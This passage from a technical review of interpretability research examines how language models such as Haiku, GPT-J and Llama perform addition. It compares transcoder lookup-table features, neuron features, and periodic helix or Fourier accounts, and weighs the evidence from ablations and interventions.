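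Many features also affect the answer directly, bypassing the next stage. The lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 promotes numbers ending in 5, and rough size features promote the numbers in their range. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last layers. These features resemble the heuristic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama, but here the heuristics feed into one another in a definite order. Ameisen and colleagues call this a "graph of heuristics" rather than a bag of heuristics.

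The graph extends the explanation from one sum to every sum in the grid, but only for the transcoder. The interventions in Haiku described above covered only 36+59.

### What a complete description covers

Ameisen and colleagues state that operand plots completely describe the features as functions, but this holds only for the 10,000 prompts in the sweep. The plots don't show how the features respond to larger numbers, other wording or other positions in the text. For instance, the lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 is also active in some academic citations and tables of figures.

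Even within the template, a plot doesn't fully describe how the feature works. It shows the feature's activation for each pair of numbers, but the feature computes that activation from the vector in the residual stream. The 10,000 prompts supply only 10,000 of the possible vectors. When researchers intervene by reversing the features for "ends in 6", the later features receive a vector that no prompt on the grid produces, so their maps don't determine how they will respond.

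The plot also depends on which transcoder the researchers trained. Larger transcoders tend to split a general feature into more specific ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found that no feature was active on all of them, and that features became less general as the transcoder grew. Similarly, a grid of 200 points in one transcoder might become several sparser grids in another. Although each map would completely describe its own feature, the maps wouldn't show which division Haiku uses, if it uses any.

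A clear map shows that Haiku's activations at that layer contain the information, and that a calculation as simple as the feature's can extract it. It doesn't show that Haiku performs this calculation or that its later layers use the result.

### How closely a transcoder follows its model

Haiku's reconstruction error of 21.7% is an average over all layers, so the error could be higher or lower for the features involved in addition. The best transcoder for the 18-layer model had an error of about 11.5%, yet its addition features were less precise than Haiku's. This difference in precision may come from the models themselves, since Haiku got every two-digit sum right and the smaller model got 98.6%. Either way, sharp maps are not evidence that a transcoder reproduces its model accurately.

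Errors accumulate when the transcoder's output replaces every MLP block. Ameisen and colleagues made this replacement in the 18-layer model and tested it on text where the original model was right but not very confident. The most likely next token stayed the same in half of the cases. When they draw a graph for one prompt, they avoid this problem by adding the missing part of each MLP output as a fixed "error node". The activations then match the original exactly, but the graph doesn't explain where the error nodes' contributions come from.

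A transcoder version of a model can match the model's activations on a prompt and still react differently to changes. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues made identical changes to the 18-layer model and to its transcoder version. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular), but they became less similar over the following layers. The researchers conclude that their circuits may be accurate at a coarse level but have substantial room for improvement. Lindsey and colleagues describe the graphs as hypotheses about the underlying model, and say they gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

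A lower reconstruction error would not necessarily solve the problem, because a transcoder can produce the right outputs by the wrong method. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a deliberately preliminary note, gives a simple example. The model takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, with two neurons for each number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random lists recovers these neurons. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra feature for this one input, although the model processes it like any other. Training rewards a transcoder for using few features at a time, and one special feature can replace three general ones. The three general features also changed to be inactive on the repeated input.

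The same thing could happen with sums that are common in a transcoder's training text. On operand plots, a common sum would appear as an isolated point in one feature's map and as a hole at the same place in the map of a more general feature. A reader could mistake the point for a sum the model has memorised, and the hole for an exception to the model's rule, when both come from the transcoder.

A cross-layer transcoder can also misrepresent the steps of a model's computation. Suppose a model computes B from A and then C from B. The transcoder can compute both B and C directly from A, because its features write to all later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows this in a toy model that evaluates logical expressions using a known circuit. The transcoder replaced a circuit of several steps with a sum of single steps and still matched the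 model's behaviour. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where cross-layer and ordinary transcoders sometimes led to sharply different accounts of the same behaviour.

The paper attributes this partly to the penalty that keeps features sparse, which is lower when features skip a step than when they represent it. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues use, the penalty on a feature depends on its activation and on the length of all its output vectors joined end to end into one vector. Joining four vectors of equal length gives a vector only twice as long. A feature that writes to four layers therefore incurs at most twice the penalty of a feature that writes to one, while four separate features would incur four times the penalty.

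Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a possible case of this. An ordinary transcoder showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer version left out this interaction. In arithmetic, a lookup-table feature that writes to many layers could likewise hide intermediate steps in how Haiku adds the two numbers.

The lookup tables could also be partly a product of the transcoder. Because of the parallelogram constraint, a transcoder needs an intermediate feature to get from separate numbers to a sum. Ameisen and colleagues describe Haiku's neurons as having the same form, so Haiku would need an intermediate step too. Gated neurons, however, can multiply their inputs, so a transcoder for a gated model might need a table of features to imitate what a few neurons do by multiplication. The joint report that Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce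 raises a related concern, that transcoders "shatter" geometric structure. Other researchers have found evidence that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometry, but attribution graphs for the same task show lookup-table features.

### Features that match neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoder features with the neurons the features are supposed to replace. They call a feature a neuron feature if its input and output directions both match those of the same neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 depending on the test. Such matches don't happen by chance, because Gemma 3 4B's residual stream has 2,560 dimensions, and the similarity of two random directions in it is typically within about 0.02 of zero.

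The researchers examined open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. With the lower cut-off of 0.6, neuron features made up 4.5% to 39.4% of the features two thirds of the way through each model. They accounted for 38% to 83% of the activations, because they were active much more often than other features. With a cut-off of 0.7 and an average over the second half of the layers, their share of activations ranged from 14% to 59% and exceeded half in seven of 13 transcoders. The paper's headline figure of over half in late layers is therefore typical, but doesn't hold for every transcoder. Early layers usually had a smaller share.

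A neuron feature is only an approximate copy of its neuron. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as its neuron, even though the neuron counted as active only when it was among the 32 strongest in the layer. The feature's map should therefore look like the neuron's map with the weaker cells removed. This may make the map easier to read, but it hides weak activity that could still affect the model.

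If a feature reflects something in the model, a second transcoder trained from a different random start should find it again. In the same layer of Gemma, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders with about 260,000 features each. In those that used the TopK method, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features on each token, about 20,000 features had a close match in the other run, and about 60% of those were neuron features. Increasing the width to a million features raised the number of matches only to 22,000. Many of the features that didn't match neurons had stayed fairly close to their random starting directions.

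The researchers conclude that most of the features a transcoder reliably learns are neuron features. This doesn't hold for the other method they tried, JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold. With JumpReLU, 67,000 features recurred in the second run but only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 54,000 stable features were something else. Most of the active features had also moved well away from their starting directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge this group but don't explain it. These unexplained features matter for Haiku's maps because Ameisen and colleagues used JumpReLU.

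The other features do less well when sensitivities are compared. For any input, the Jacobian of an MLP block is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Olah suggests comparing Jacobians to check whether a transcoder uses the same mechanism as the model. In Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. The neuron features alone scored the same, and all the other features together scored only about 0.05. This transcoder used JumpReLU, so the result applies to that method too. Olah doesn't expect a perfect match, since a model that spreads its features over several neurons will have a blurred Jacobian. But features that describe real computation should contribute more than these did.

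The test also covers only small changes within one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not compare how the transcoder and the model respond to larger interventions.

### The test on addition

Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked for neuron features in a circuit that researchers already understood fairly well. Feucht and colleagues had traced much of Llama-3.1-8B's addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, which write to a 16-dimensional subspace of the model's activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched three transcoders for features that write to the same subspace. They counted a feature if the component of its output vector inside the subspace was at least 0.4 times as long as the whole vector.

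In a transcoder with 131,072 features, 87 qualified. Of these, 63 had output directions with a similarity above 0.7 to that of one of the 28 neurons, and the other 24 matched less well. The researchers then mapped all 87 features on every pair of numbers from 1 to 99. The maps of the 63 had an average correlation of 0.78 with the maps of their matching neurons. Only ten of the other 24 were active on addition prompts. The maps of those ten had some periodic structure but didn't closely match any one neuron, though a weighted combination of all 28 neurons could predict them.

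To measure the features' effects, the researchers subtracted each feature's contribution from the real MLP block's output:

| Removed from layer 18 | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 63 features that closely match neurons | 75.2% |
| The 24 other features | No noticeable change |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |

In the main text, the paper attributes the fall to 30.6% to neuron features, but the detailed results show that accuracy fell that far only when all 87 features were removed. Removing the 63 lowered accuracy by 19 points and removing the 24 barely changed it, yet removing both lowered it by 64 points. The model may still work with part of the signal missing, with the 24 features carrying enough of it to make up for some of the loss. This would also explain why accuracy fell to 43.7% when the researchers reversed the 63 features instead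 of removing them.

Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the 24 features as artefacts of incomplete training. Their maps support this, but the ablations leave some doubt, because removing the 24 after the 63 made a difference of about 45 points. However, a large effect doesn't prove that a feature is real. The 28 neurons write their results to this subspace, so subtracting almost any large vector from it could damage the model's arithmetic, even if the vector doesn't correspond to a unit the model uses.

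The clearest result is that, for most of these features, the transcoder map largely reproduces a map that researchers could have made directly from a neuron. However, the search favoured this result because it was limited to features that write where the 28 neurons write. It would have excluded a lookup-table feature that writes elsewhere.

### Maps of the remaining features

A researcher can check the map of a neuron feature against the neuron itself. Other transcoder features have no single counterpart in the model, so a clear map of one is weaker evidence about the model's computation. Some of these features may still describe real combinations of neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons were active, none of them specific to the colour. The transcoder had features for red that combined two to four neurons. When such a feature was active,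 the activations of a neuron in the combination formed a group separate from that neuron's unrelated uses.

Transcoders were also much better than neurons at detecting particular pairs of words. For 75.6% of the pairs tested, the text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the right pair, compared with almost none for neurons. A lookup-table feature also responds to a specific combination, so a transcoder might be able to isolate it even if a single neuron cannot. But detecting a combination doesn't show that the model uses it, and Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents such features.

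Cross-layer features are harder to judge. In two open cross-layer transcoders, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that the links across layers are unfaithful. Another possible explanation is that these features correctly combine neurons in several layers that do the same job together, and so do not closely match any one of them.

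Besides the interventions, the best evidence for Haiku's addition features is that Ameisen and colleagues found similar families of features in the 18-layer model, using a separately trained transcoder. The general pattern is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run, although two transcoders with the same design could share the same bias towards lookup tables. The exact boundaries of individual maps are less certain. If a model represents size on a continuous scale, one transcoder might cover it with patches centred on 36 and 60 and another with patches centred on 34 and 57. Both would give the right approximate sum, but neither set of centres would correspond to anything in the model.

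## Periodic maps and the Fourier account of addition

Many of the clearest arithmetic maps have stripes two, five or ten apart. These stripes led to the view that a language model stores a number as its position on several circles, one for each period, and adds two numbers by adding their positions on every circle. On this view a striped map shows one part of a systematic method, whereas on the "bag of heuristics" account it shows one rule of thumb among many.

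### Approximate size and exact remainders

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) developed an early version of this view in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's 48-layer GPT-2-XL on sums of numbers up to 260, until it got 99.7% of unseen sums right. They then projected the output of each attention and MLP block onto the number tokens. For "Put together 15 and 93", some blocks raised the scores of all numbers near 108. Others raised the scores of all numbers that have the same remainder as 108 when divided by a given number. For example, the MLP block in layer 33 raised the scores of even numbers. Fourier transforms of these scores had peaks at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

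To see what the waves did, Zhou and colleagues removed either the slow waves (periods above 10.4) or the fast ones from the blocks' outputs and measured accuracy again:

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLP blocks | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without slow waves in the MLP blocks, the answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but usually had the right last digit. Without fast waves in attention, they were off by less than 6. In this model, MLP blocks supplied the approximate size of the answer, and attention supplied most of the information about remainders. The MLP blocks must have supplied some information about remainders too, since removing the fast waves from both did far more damage than removing them from attention alone.

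### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a more specific mechanism for models without fine-tuning. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99, and looked most closely at GPT-J because its neurons are not gated. After GPT-J's first layer, the vectors for different numbers had strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Those for 0 to 99 also drifted steadily in one direction. A point that circles while moving along a line traces a helix, so they modelled the vector for a number a as

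h(a) ≈ C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

where C is a matrix fitted by regression. The list has nine functions, one for the line and two for each of the four circles. The period of 100 was partly a guess from the decimal system. The evidence for the period of 2 was also fragile at first, because its peak appeared with 360 numbers but not with 361. Interventions later showed that it mattered.

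A good fit does not show that the model uses the helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark patched the fitted vector for a into a prompt with a different first number and measured how much the logit of the answer to a+b rose. At the best layer, the logit rose by 7.21 with the helix vector and by 8.34 with the real vector. Keeping only the nine directions in which the vectors varied most raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect.

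The helix therefore captures most of the information about a number that GPT-J needs for addition. It does less well for other tasks. For whole-number division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation x−a=0, the nine directions of greatest variation worked at least as well as the helix. GPT-J's representation of numbers probably has further structure that those tasks use.

Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that GPT-J adds in four steps, which they identify with the Clock algorithm from small networks:

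1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own positions in the text.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. MLP blocks 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for a+b.
4. MLP blocks 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

### Fitting the neuron maps

To check steps 3 and 4, they estimated every neuron's effect on the answer and kept the top 4,587, about 1% of the total. With all the others fixed at their averages, GPT-J still completed 80% of the prompts. They then mapped each neuron's preactivation, the weighted sum before the nonlinearity, and fitted this formula to the map:

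N(a, b) = Σ_t [ c_t × t + Σ_T c_Tt × cos(2π(t − d_Tt)/T) ]

Here t stands for a, b and a+b in turn, and T for the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The c terms set the strength of each component and the d terms shift the waves. The fit uses 27 parameters to describe each neuron's map of 10,000 cells. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the neurons' real values with the fitted ones, the model kept about 75% of its performance. The fits were generally better for neurons with more influence on the answer.

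Neurons up to layer 18 depended mainly on waves in a or b separately, while neurons from layer 19 onward depended mainly on waves in a+b. Plain neurons have to work in this order because of the parallelogram constraint.

The evidence is weakest on how the model turns waves in a and b into waves in a+b. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLP blocks multiply sines and cosines, as the Clock requires, but they could not isolate this step. The Pizza algorithm from small networks also starts with circles for a and b and ends with a circle for a+b, so finding these circles can't show which algorithm the model uses. They nevertheless treat the helix for a+b as compelling evidence of the Clock in all three models. The helix is good evidence that GPT-J adds with periodic representations, but weak evidence for the Clock in particular. In Llama, the helix for a+b also had less influence on the answer,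 which they suggest may be because Llama's neurons are gated.

They suggest that a model might use circles because small errors on a line are enough to confuse neighbouring numbers, while neighbours are far apart on circles with short periods. A straight line fitted GPT-J's numbers almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.997, but adding positions along that line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100. GPT-J itself got more than 80% right.

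GPT-J's mistakes also suggest a periodic method. When it answered with a wrong number, the answer was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more, which suggests that forgotten carries didn't cause them. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the errors to the final step, where the strongest wave in the answer scores usually has a period of 10, so it also raises the scores of the numbers 10 above and 10 below the correct answer.

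### Adding months in base ten

Feucht and colleagues showed that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, computing 8+6=14 with the same machinery it uses for ordinary sums, and only then converting 14 to February. It doesn't move halfway round a circle of 12 months, even though other researchers had found that language models place the months on such a circle in calendar order.

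They found this with distributed alignment search, which looks for the directions in the model's activations that carry a particular quantity. For the starting month, the method works as follows:

1. Take two prompts, such as "two months after April" and "six months after October".
2. Run both, and replace part of the first prompt's activation with the corresponding part from the second.
3. Adjust which part to replace until the model gives the answer that a change of starting month should produce, here two months after October, or December.
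4. Test the result on new pairs of prompts.

If h₁ and h₂ are the two activations and the columns of R are the directions found, the new activation is

h = h₁ + R(Rᵀh₂ − Rᵀh₁)

The model's weights stay fixed, and only R changes. Feucht and colleagues used up to 16 of the 4,096 possible directions, always at the last position in the prompt.

Just before the MLP block in layer 18, replacing the starting month succeeded on 93.4% of test pairs, and replacing the number of months succeeded on 97.5%. Just after the block, success for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, but replacing the final answer succeeded on 85.2% of pairs. The block therefore seems to combine the two inputs. Questions about weekdays and hours gave similar results. So did plain addition, although its two numbers were harder to separate before the block, with success rates of 62% and 64%.

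Because a search trained to change the answer might find directions the model doesn't normally use, Feucht and colleagues also moved activations between tasks. When they put the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered February. Across months, these transfers succeeded about as often as the model normally answers correctly.

In the other direction, when the researchers put the activation from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model answered 14 or sometimes 114, and never gave the name of a month. If answers with an extra hundred count as correct, the model produced the predicted sum in over 60% of cases. Activations for sums of 9 and 21 led to different numbers, although both sums correspond to September and would be at the same point on a circle of 12.

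The months circle is present at the position of the month's name, but the researchers couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer at the last position until layers 22 to 25, after the model had computed the sum in layer 18. A clear circular representation of a concept therefore doesn't guarantee that the model uses that circle to calculate.

The model's errors fit the same explanation. It answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% when the sum was larger and it had to convert the sum back to the range from 1 to 12. Yet in 63% of transfers from month questions the model had got wrong, the addition prompt produced the right sum. For example, the model gave the wrong month for "twenty months after October", but the addition prompt produced 30, which is correct. The model can add correctly and then fail at the conversion, a step that Feucht and colleagues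 did not trace.

How Llama numbers the weekdays is less clear. Transfers to addition suggested that it counts Monday as 5 rather than 1, but a later experiment worked best with Saturday as 0. The researchers say they don't understand the numbering.

### The 28 neurons in layer 18

The search gave a set of directions that carry the sum, so Feucht and colleagues next looked for neurons that write to them. For each neuron in the layer-18 MLP block, they measured how much of its output vector lay within the addition subspace:

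ω = (length of the part inside the subspace) / (length of the whole vector)

They chose a threshold of 0.4 by eye, and 28 neurons passed it, about 0.2% of the neurons in the block. Using the same threshold, they found 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All but one of these were among the 28.

The neurons were not selected for being periodic, but when the researchers averaged each neuron's activation over prompts with the same sum, every neuron had a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Each neuron also wrote mainly to the sine and cosine directions for its period, which the researchers had found separately by training linear readouts on plain addition. This match between when a neuron is active and what it writes is stronger evidence than stripes alone.

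The effects of changing these neurons were large:

| Task | Unchanged | The 28 set to zero | All others in the block set to zero | Signs of the 28 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 1 to 100 | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 3.0% |
| Months, adding 1 to 12 | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 14.6% |
| Weekdays, adding 1 to 7 | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 20.4% |
| Hours, adding 1 to 24 | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 16.3% |

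For addition, accuracy fell from about 95% to 24% without the 28 neurons, but only to 86% when they were the only active neurons in the block. They therefore account for most of the block's contribution to accuracy on these tasks. The rest of the model was intact in both tests, so the 28 neurons are not a complete circuit for addition. When only the 28 were active, the new errors were mostly on sums of two large numbers. Feucht and colleagues suspect that their threshold missed some neurons with long periods.

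### Gate and up maps

Separate maps of the gate and up inputs show how the neurons combine the two numbers. On questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons had a gate that depended mainly on one number and an up input that depended mainly on the other.

For example, neuron 8887 has a period of 5. Its gate is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, which gives stripes in one direction. Its up input is active when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of 5, which gives stripes in the other direction. The product of the two is large only where the stripes cross, in a grid of points five apart. A map of the activation alone would show the grid but not how the neuron produces it.

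Neuron 8409, with a period of 10, is mixed. Both of its inputs depend on both numbers, and the up input is negative when the problem is seven hours after 06:00 or seventeen hours after 16:00. On plain addition, where all 28 neurons are mixed, the two numbers may already be partly combined when they reach the block. That would also explain why the search had trouble separating them.

Split neurons could supply the products of sines and cosines that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find in GPT-J, since gated neurons perform multiplication. Feucht and colleagues suggest that splitting helps the model combine the two numbers in this way. But they did not show that the neurons follow the Clock's formula, and the mixed neurons in plain addition would need a different explanation.

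### Working through 18+4

For example, the time four hours after 18:00 is given by the sum 18 + 4 = 22, which belongs at an angle of 360° × 22/T on a circle with period T. The table shows how much we could learn about the answer from each circle if it were perfectly accurate.

| Period | Remainders of 18 and 4 | Remainder of the sum | Angle | Possible answers from 0 to 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0° | All 50 even numbers |
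| 5 | 3 and 4 | 2 | 144° | 2, 7, 12, 17, … |
| 10 | 8 and 4 | 2 | 72° | 2, 12, 22, 32, … |
| 20 | 18 and 4 | 2 | 36° | 2, 22, 42, 62, 82 |
| 50 | 18 and 4 | 22 | 158.4° | 22, 72 |
| 100 | 18 and 4 | 22 | 79.2° | 22 |

Feucht and colleagues plotted the real neurons for this question on the circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20. Each neuron contributes an arrow, its output vector multiplied by its activation. The arrows for one period point in various directions, but their sum points approximately to 22, so no single neuron has to identify the right remainder.

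With perfect accuracy, the circle of 100 would be enough. But 22 and 23 are only 3.6° apart on it, while on the circle of 2 they are on opposite sides. To see how much this helps, suppose that all six circles count equally and that each possible answer n gets the score

score(n) = Σ_T cos(2π(n − 22)/T)

The answer 22 scores 6, while 21 and 23 score 3.06. The next-highest score among numbers below 100 is 3.5, shared by 2, 42, 62 and 82. Without the circle of 2, the score of 22 drops to 5 and the scores of 21 and 23 rise to 4.06, so the lead of 22 over them shrinks from 2.94 to 0.94.

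Llama behaves similarly. Two of the 28 neurons have a period of 2. The first is active when an even and an odd number make an odd sum, and the second when two even numbers make an even sum. Their output vectors point in almost the same direction, but the second neuron's activation is always negative, so they push the answer in opposite directions. When Feucht and colleagues set only these two neurons to zero on month questions, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity.

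The score also suggests why transfers from months sometimes gave 114 instead of 14. All six periods divide 100 evenly, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. Something else has to supply the hundreds digit, which questions about months never need.

In a further test, the researchers used the directions they had found in plain addition to move the activations to a chosen position on the circles. On average, this changed the answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours as intended. But they had to make the circles ten times their natural size, and the results varied between prompts, with the method largely failing for "Three months after January".

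Goodfire, the company where some of the researchers work, also published a plain-language account, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. It presents steering as proof that the model computes with these circles, although it acknowledges in a note that the steering signal was enlarged and that the explanation is incomplete. Steering with a signal many times its normal size shows what the directions can do to the answer. It doesn't show how much they normally affect it, for which the ablations are better evidence.

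### Waves or heuristics

The periodic account and the heuristics account partly describe the same neurons. Nikankin and colleagues list remainders and numerical ranges among their heuristics. A unit that responds to sums ending in 2 follows a remainder rule and is also a periodic unit with sharp edges. Neuron 8887 could count as a heuristic for "the hour is a multiple of 5 and the number to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5", or as a small lookup table.

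A Fourier fit alone cannot show whether waves describe a map well, because a sum of enough waves can reproduce any map. The number of waves needed is a better test. On the numbers from 0 to 99, five waves reproduce the rule "ends in 9" exactly. The rule "begins with 9" covers 9 and the numbers from 90 to 99, and by calculation its eight strongest waves account for only 82% of the variation. The pattern becomes even less regular with larger numbers, since the next block runs from 900 to 999. The plain rule is therefore a much better description than a list of periods for the leading-digit features that Ameisen and colleagues found.

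The bigger disagreement is about whether neurons work together. The heuristic account says they work independently, whereas in the periodic account neurons with the same period work together, and their combined output has a meaning that no single neuron has. Feucht and colleagues provide good evidence of this in Llama. They found six neurons with a period of 5, but there are 25 possible pairs of remainders, so the neurons can't just divide the pairs among themselves. The neurons' combined arrow still pointed to roughly the right remainder as the starting hour changed.

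This doesn't rule out the heuristic neurons. Nikankin and colleagues searched 16 layers of a closely related model and chose neurons by their effect on the answer, while the 28 neurons come from a single layer. Some of the heuristic neurons, such as the one for sums from about 240 to 270, are in the last layers and promote particular answers directly. A model could add with periodic neurons in the middle layers and then use rules about size and digits to choose the answer token. Kantamneni and Tegmark also noted that some of the published Llama neurons look different from those they had found in GPT-J, and thought Llama probably uses a modified algorithm.

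Transcoders could also make the disagreement look larger than it is if they split a continuous circle with a period of 10 into ten features, one for each last digit.

### Periodic peaks without usable remainders

Periodic structure can also appear where there is no usable information about remainders. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined number embeddings in many models and found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in all of them, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, and in older word vectors. The same peaks appeared in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text.

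To test whether the embeddings contain usable remainders, they trained a linear classifier to predict a number's remainder from its embedding. They measured success with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect prediction. These are the results for models of about 300 million parameters, trained on the same ten billion tokens:

| Source of the representation | Peaks at 2, 5 and 10 | κ for period 2 | κ for period 10 |
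|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent network | Yes | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM, an older recurrent network | Yes | About 0 | About 0 |
| Frequency of each number in the text | Yes | About 0 | About 0 |

The LSTM's peak at a period of 10 was actually larger than the transformer's. Fu and colleagues explain this with a theorem. A peak is necessary for a linear classifier to succeed, but it isn't sufficient. To see why, write a number as n = r + 10m, where r is its last digit, and give it the one-dimensional embedding

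e(n) = A × r + B × m

When B is very small, numbers ending in 3 lie close to 3A and a classifier can separate them from the rest, but when B is large, numbers with different last digits are mixed along the line. The peak has the same height in both cases because it depends only on the differences between the average embeddings for each last digit, and B shifts all these averages equally. The height doesn't measure how widely individual numbers are spread around their averages.

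Fu and colleagues criticise earlier studies, including those by Nanda and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues, for inferring too much from spectra. They are right about spectra, but these two studies also removed Fourier components and measured how much worse the model performed. The criticism applies more strongly to claims based only on spectral peaks in a model's embeddings.

The researchers also changed the training text to find out where usable remainders come from. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random in proportion to its overall frequency, the peaks remained but κ fell to chance level. When they kept the sequences of numbers but swapped them between texts, κ for a period of 10 fell from 85 to 29. When each passage had at most one number, κ was 45. The models therefore learn remainders partly from the words around a number and partly from other numbers nearby.

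Training on addition alone can also produce them, depending on how the model splits numbers into tokens. When sums had up to nine digits and each token held three, κ was nearly perfect for periods of 2, 5 and 10. Each output token is then a sum modulo 1,000, so the model has to learn modular addition. When every number and sum fitted in one token, the result depended on the training method and the random starting point, and κ stayed near chance. This may explain why Zhou and colleagues found no periodic features in a copy of GPT-2-XL that they trained from scratch on single-token sums. That copy reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one.

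### Other shapes in the activations

Even a usable representation may encode a different quantity from the one a researcher has in mind. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied 108 quantities in two-digit addition and multiplication, such as digits, carries and partial products, using the same three models in which Kantamneni and Tegmark had found helices. For each quantity, they asked whether the activations before the answer encode it, what shape those activations form, whether the shape comes from a related quantity, and whether the answer depends on it.

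The activations encoded 89% of the quantities tested across models and layers. In all 338 cases where the evidence clearly favoured one exact shape, it was a ribbon or a torus. A ribbon is a helix that widens or narrows as the value increases, and a torus combines two circles. An ordinary helix is a special case of a ribbon, so this result refines the earlier finding.

Under the researchers' rule, only 19% of the shapes belonged to the quantity itself, and the other 81% were inherited from related quantities. This strict rule removes the directions that encode related quantities, and counts a shape as the quantity's own only if the evidence for it then becomes stronger. Some quantities could hardly pass. For example, the last digit of a product depends entirely on the product of the two factors' last digits, so removing the directions for the second quantity should also remove the shape for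 the first. Inherited shapes affected the answer about as often as the others (42% of cases compared with 41%), so the 81% doesn't mean that most of the shapes are useless.

The effects in Llama were small. For addition, removing all the directions that encode a quantity lowered accuracy by an average of 6.3 points, and removing only those of its shape lowered it by 2.0. The same removals in GPT-J lowered accuracy by 21.5 and 15.0 points. Feucht and colleagues saw a 70-point fall in Llama, but Kumar and colleagues averaged over many quantities and five layers, which in Llama were 4, 8, 16, 24 and 28 and so didn't include layer 18. The two results are compatible, but the smaller effects are a reason not to assume that every shape in Llama's activations is part of the calculation.

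In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave sums of three ten-digit numbers to Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba that writes one digit at a time. In the last layer, the activations formed ten clusters, one for each digit the model was about to write. Within each cluster, they were arranged by the carry from the columns to the right. The clusters for 9 and 0 were far apart, not next to each other as they would be on a clock face with ten digits.

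The carry seemed to vary continuously. Wen and colleagues define a "carry potential", which adds up the columns to the right of a digit with decreasing weights. In 123+392+136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11. The potential at the hundreds digit is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51, and rounding down gives the correct carry of 1. They propose that the model estimates this potential with some random error and then rounds it down. Mistakes should then be most common when the potential is near a whole number, where a small error changes the carry, and they found this pattern. Their formula explained 80% of the variation in the error rate.

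They also moved activations along the direction from one carry to the next. Activations already close to the boundary needed a smaller push to change the model's answer. In another test, they corrected the model's digits by combining estimates of the column's own sum and of the carry, both read from its activations. Replacing the estimated carry with the true one raised accuracy from 86.7% to 96.0%, while replacing the estimated column sum raised it only to 90.5%. Most of the errors therefore came from the carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark had found no such link to carries in GPT-J's mistakes.

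The clusters don't rule out circles elsewhere in Qwen. Wen and colleagues focused on the last layer, where the activations have to separate the ten digit tokens. The evidence for circular addition in GPT-J and Llama comes mainly from the middle layers. A model could first use circles to add, then group the results by output digit.

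## Sweeps of a single quantity: years, line length and curve orientation

A sweep can also vary a single quantity, such as the angle of a curve or the number of characters so far on a line. The resulting tuning curves often have a single peak, with different units peaking at different values. Together, these units may represent one continuous quantity, even though each looks like a detector for a small range of values.

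### Curve detectors in an image network

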